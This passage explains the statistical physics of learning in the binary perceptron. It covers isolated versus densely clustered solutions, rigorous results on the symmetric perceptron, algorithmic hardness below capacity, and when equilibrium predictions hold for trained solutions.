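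Below this capacity there are exponentially many solutions, but Huang and Kabashima calculated in 2014 that a typical one is isolated, meaning that reaching any other requires changing a sizeable fraction of the weights. A rough estimate with 1,000 weights and 500 patterns shows why. About 25 patterns are so close to the decision boundary that changing one weight could misclassify them. The change has the wrong sign for about half of those, so it typically causes about 13 mistakes. The chance that it causes none is a few in a million, so probably none of the 1,000 possible single-weight changes gives another solution.

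This describes a frozen REM, which suggests that learning should take exponential time. Simulated annealing, which follows the Boltzmann distribution while slowly lowering the temperature, does get stuck in large systems. But simple algorithms derived from message passing find solutions for thousands of weights at loads up to about 0.7.

Baldassi and colleagues explained the discrepancy in 2015. Instead of counting all solutions equally, they weighted each one by the number of other solutions within a given distance, and found dense clusters containing exponentially many solutions. Successful algorithms end up in these clusters, but an equilibrium calculation misses them because they are too rare to contribute to the ordinary entropy.

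The rigorous results mostly concern a symmetric version, in which the dot product with each pattern must lie between −κ√n and κ√n. Two groups (Perkins and Xu; Abbe, Li and Sly) proved in 2021 that typical solutions of this version are isolated at every load below capacity. Abbe, Li and Sly then proved that, at low enough load, a rare connected cluster of solutions extends across much of the space, and that an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it. So learning can be easy even when typical solutions are isolated.

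Rare clusters don't make every solvable instance easy. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues showed in 2022 that in the symmetric problem with small κ, algorithms whose output changes little when the patterns change slightly fail at loads far below capacity. The best known efficient algorithm works only up to a load of order κ². For κ = 0.1, that is 0.01, ignoring a constant factor, while solutions exist up to α ≈ 0.27.

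### Which predictions apply to trained solutions

Equilibrium calculations still give limits on every algorithm. No training method can find a configuration with energy below the ground-state energy, or fit a binary perceptron to random patterns when no solution exists.

Predictions about typical solutions are less secure, because they apply only if training selects all solutions of equal energy with equal probability. These include predictions of the overlap between two solutions, their robustness to changes in the weights and their average test error. Baldassi and colleagues found that when the labels come from another binary perceptron, solutions in dense clusters generalise better than typical ones, so the equilibrium calculation overestimates their test error.

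A search that reaches a nearly optimal energy hasn't necessarily come close to the ground-state configuration either. In the tree with shares of 0.3 and 0.7, the efficient search comes within about 2% of the ground-state energy. But it ends on the best branch, while the ground state is on one of the many others, so the two configurations usually have nothing in common.

A modeller can test whether a trained solution is typical by changing a few weights at random and measuring how much the loss rises. In the example with 1,000 weights and 500 patterns, a typical solution makes about 13 mistakes after one weight changes. If a trained solution makes only two or three, it probably belongs to a denser region, and the modeller should count each solution in proportion to its number of neighbours before making predictions. Without this adjustment, the modeller should use the equilibrium calculation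 only as a bound.
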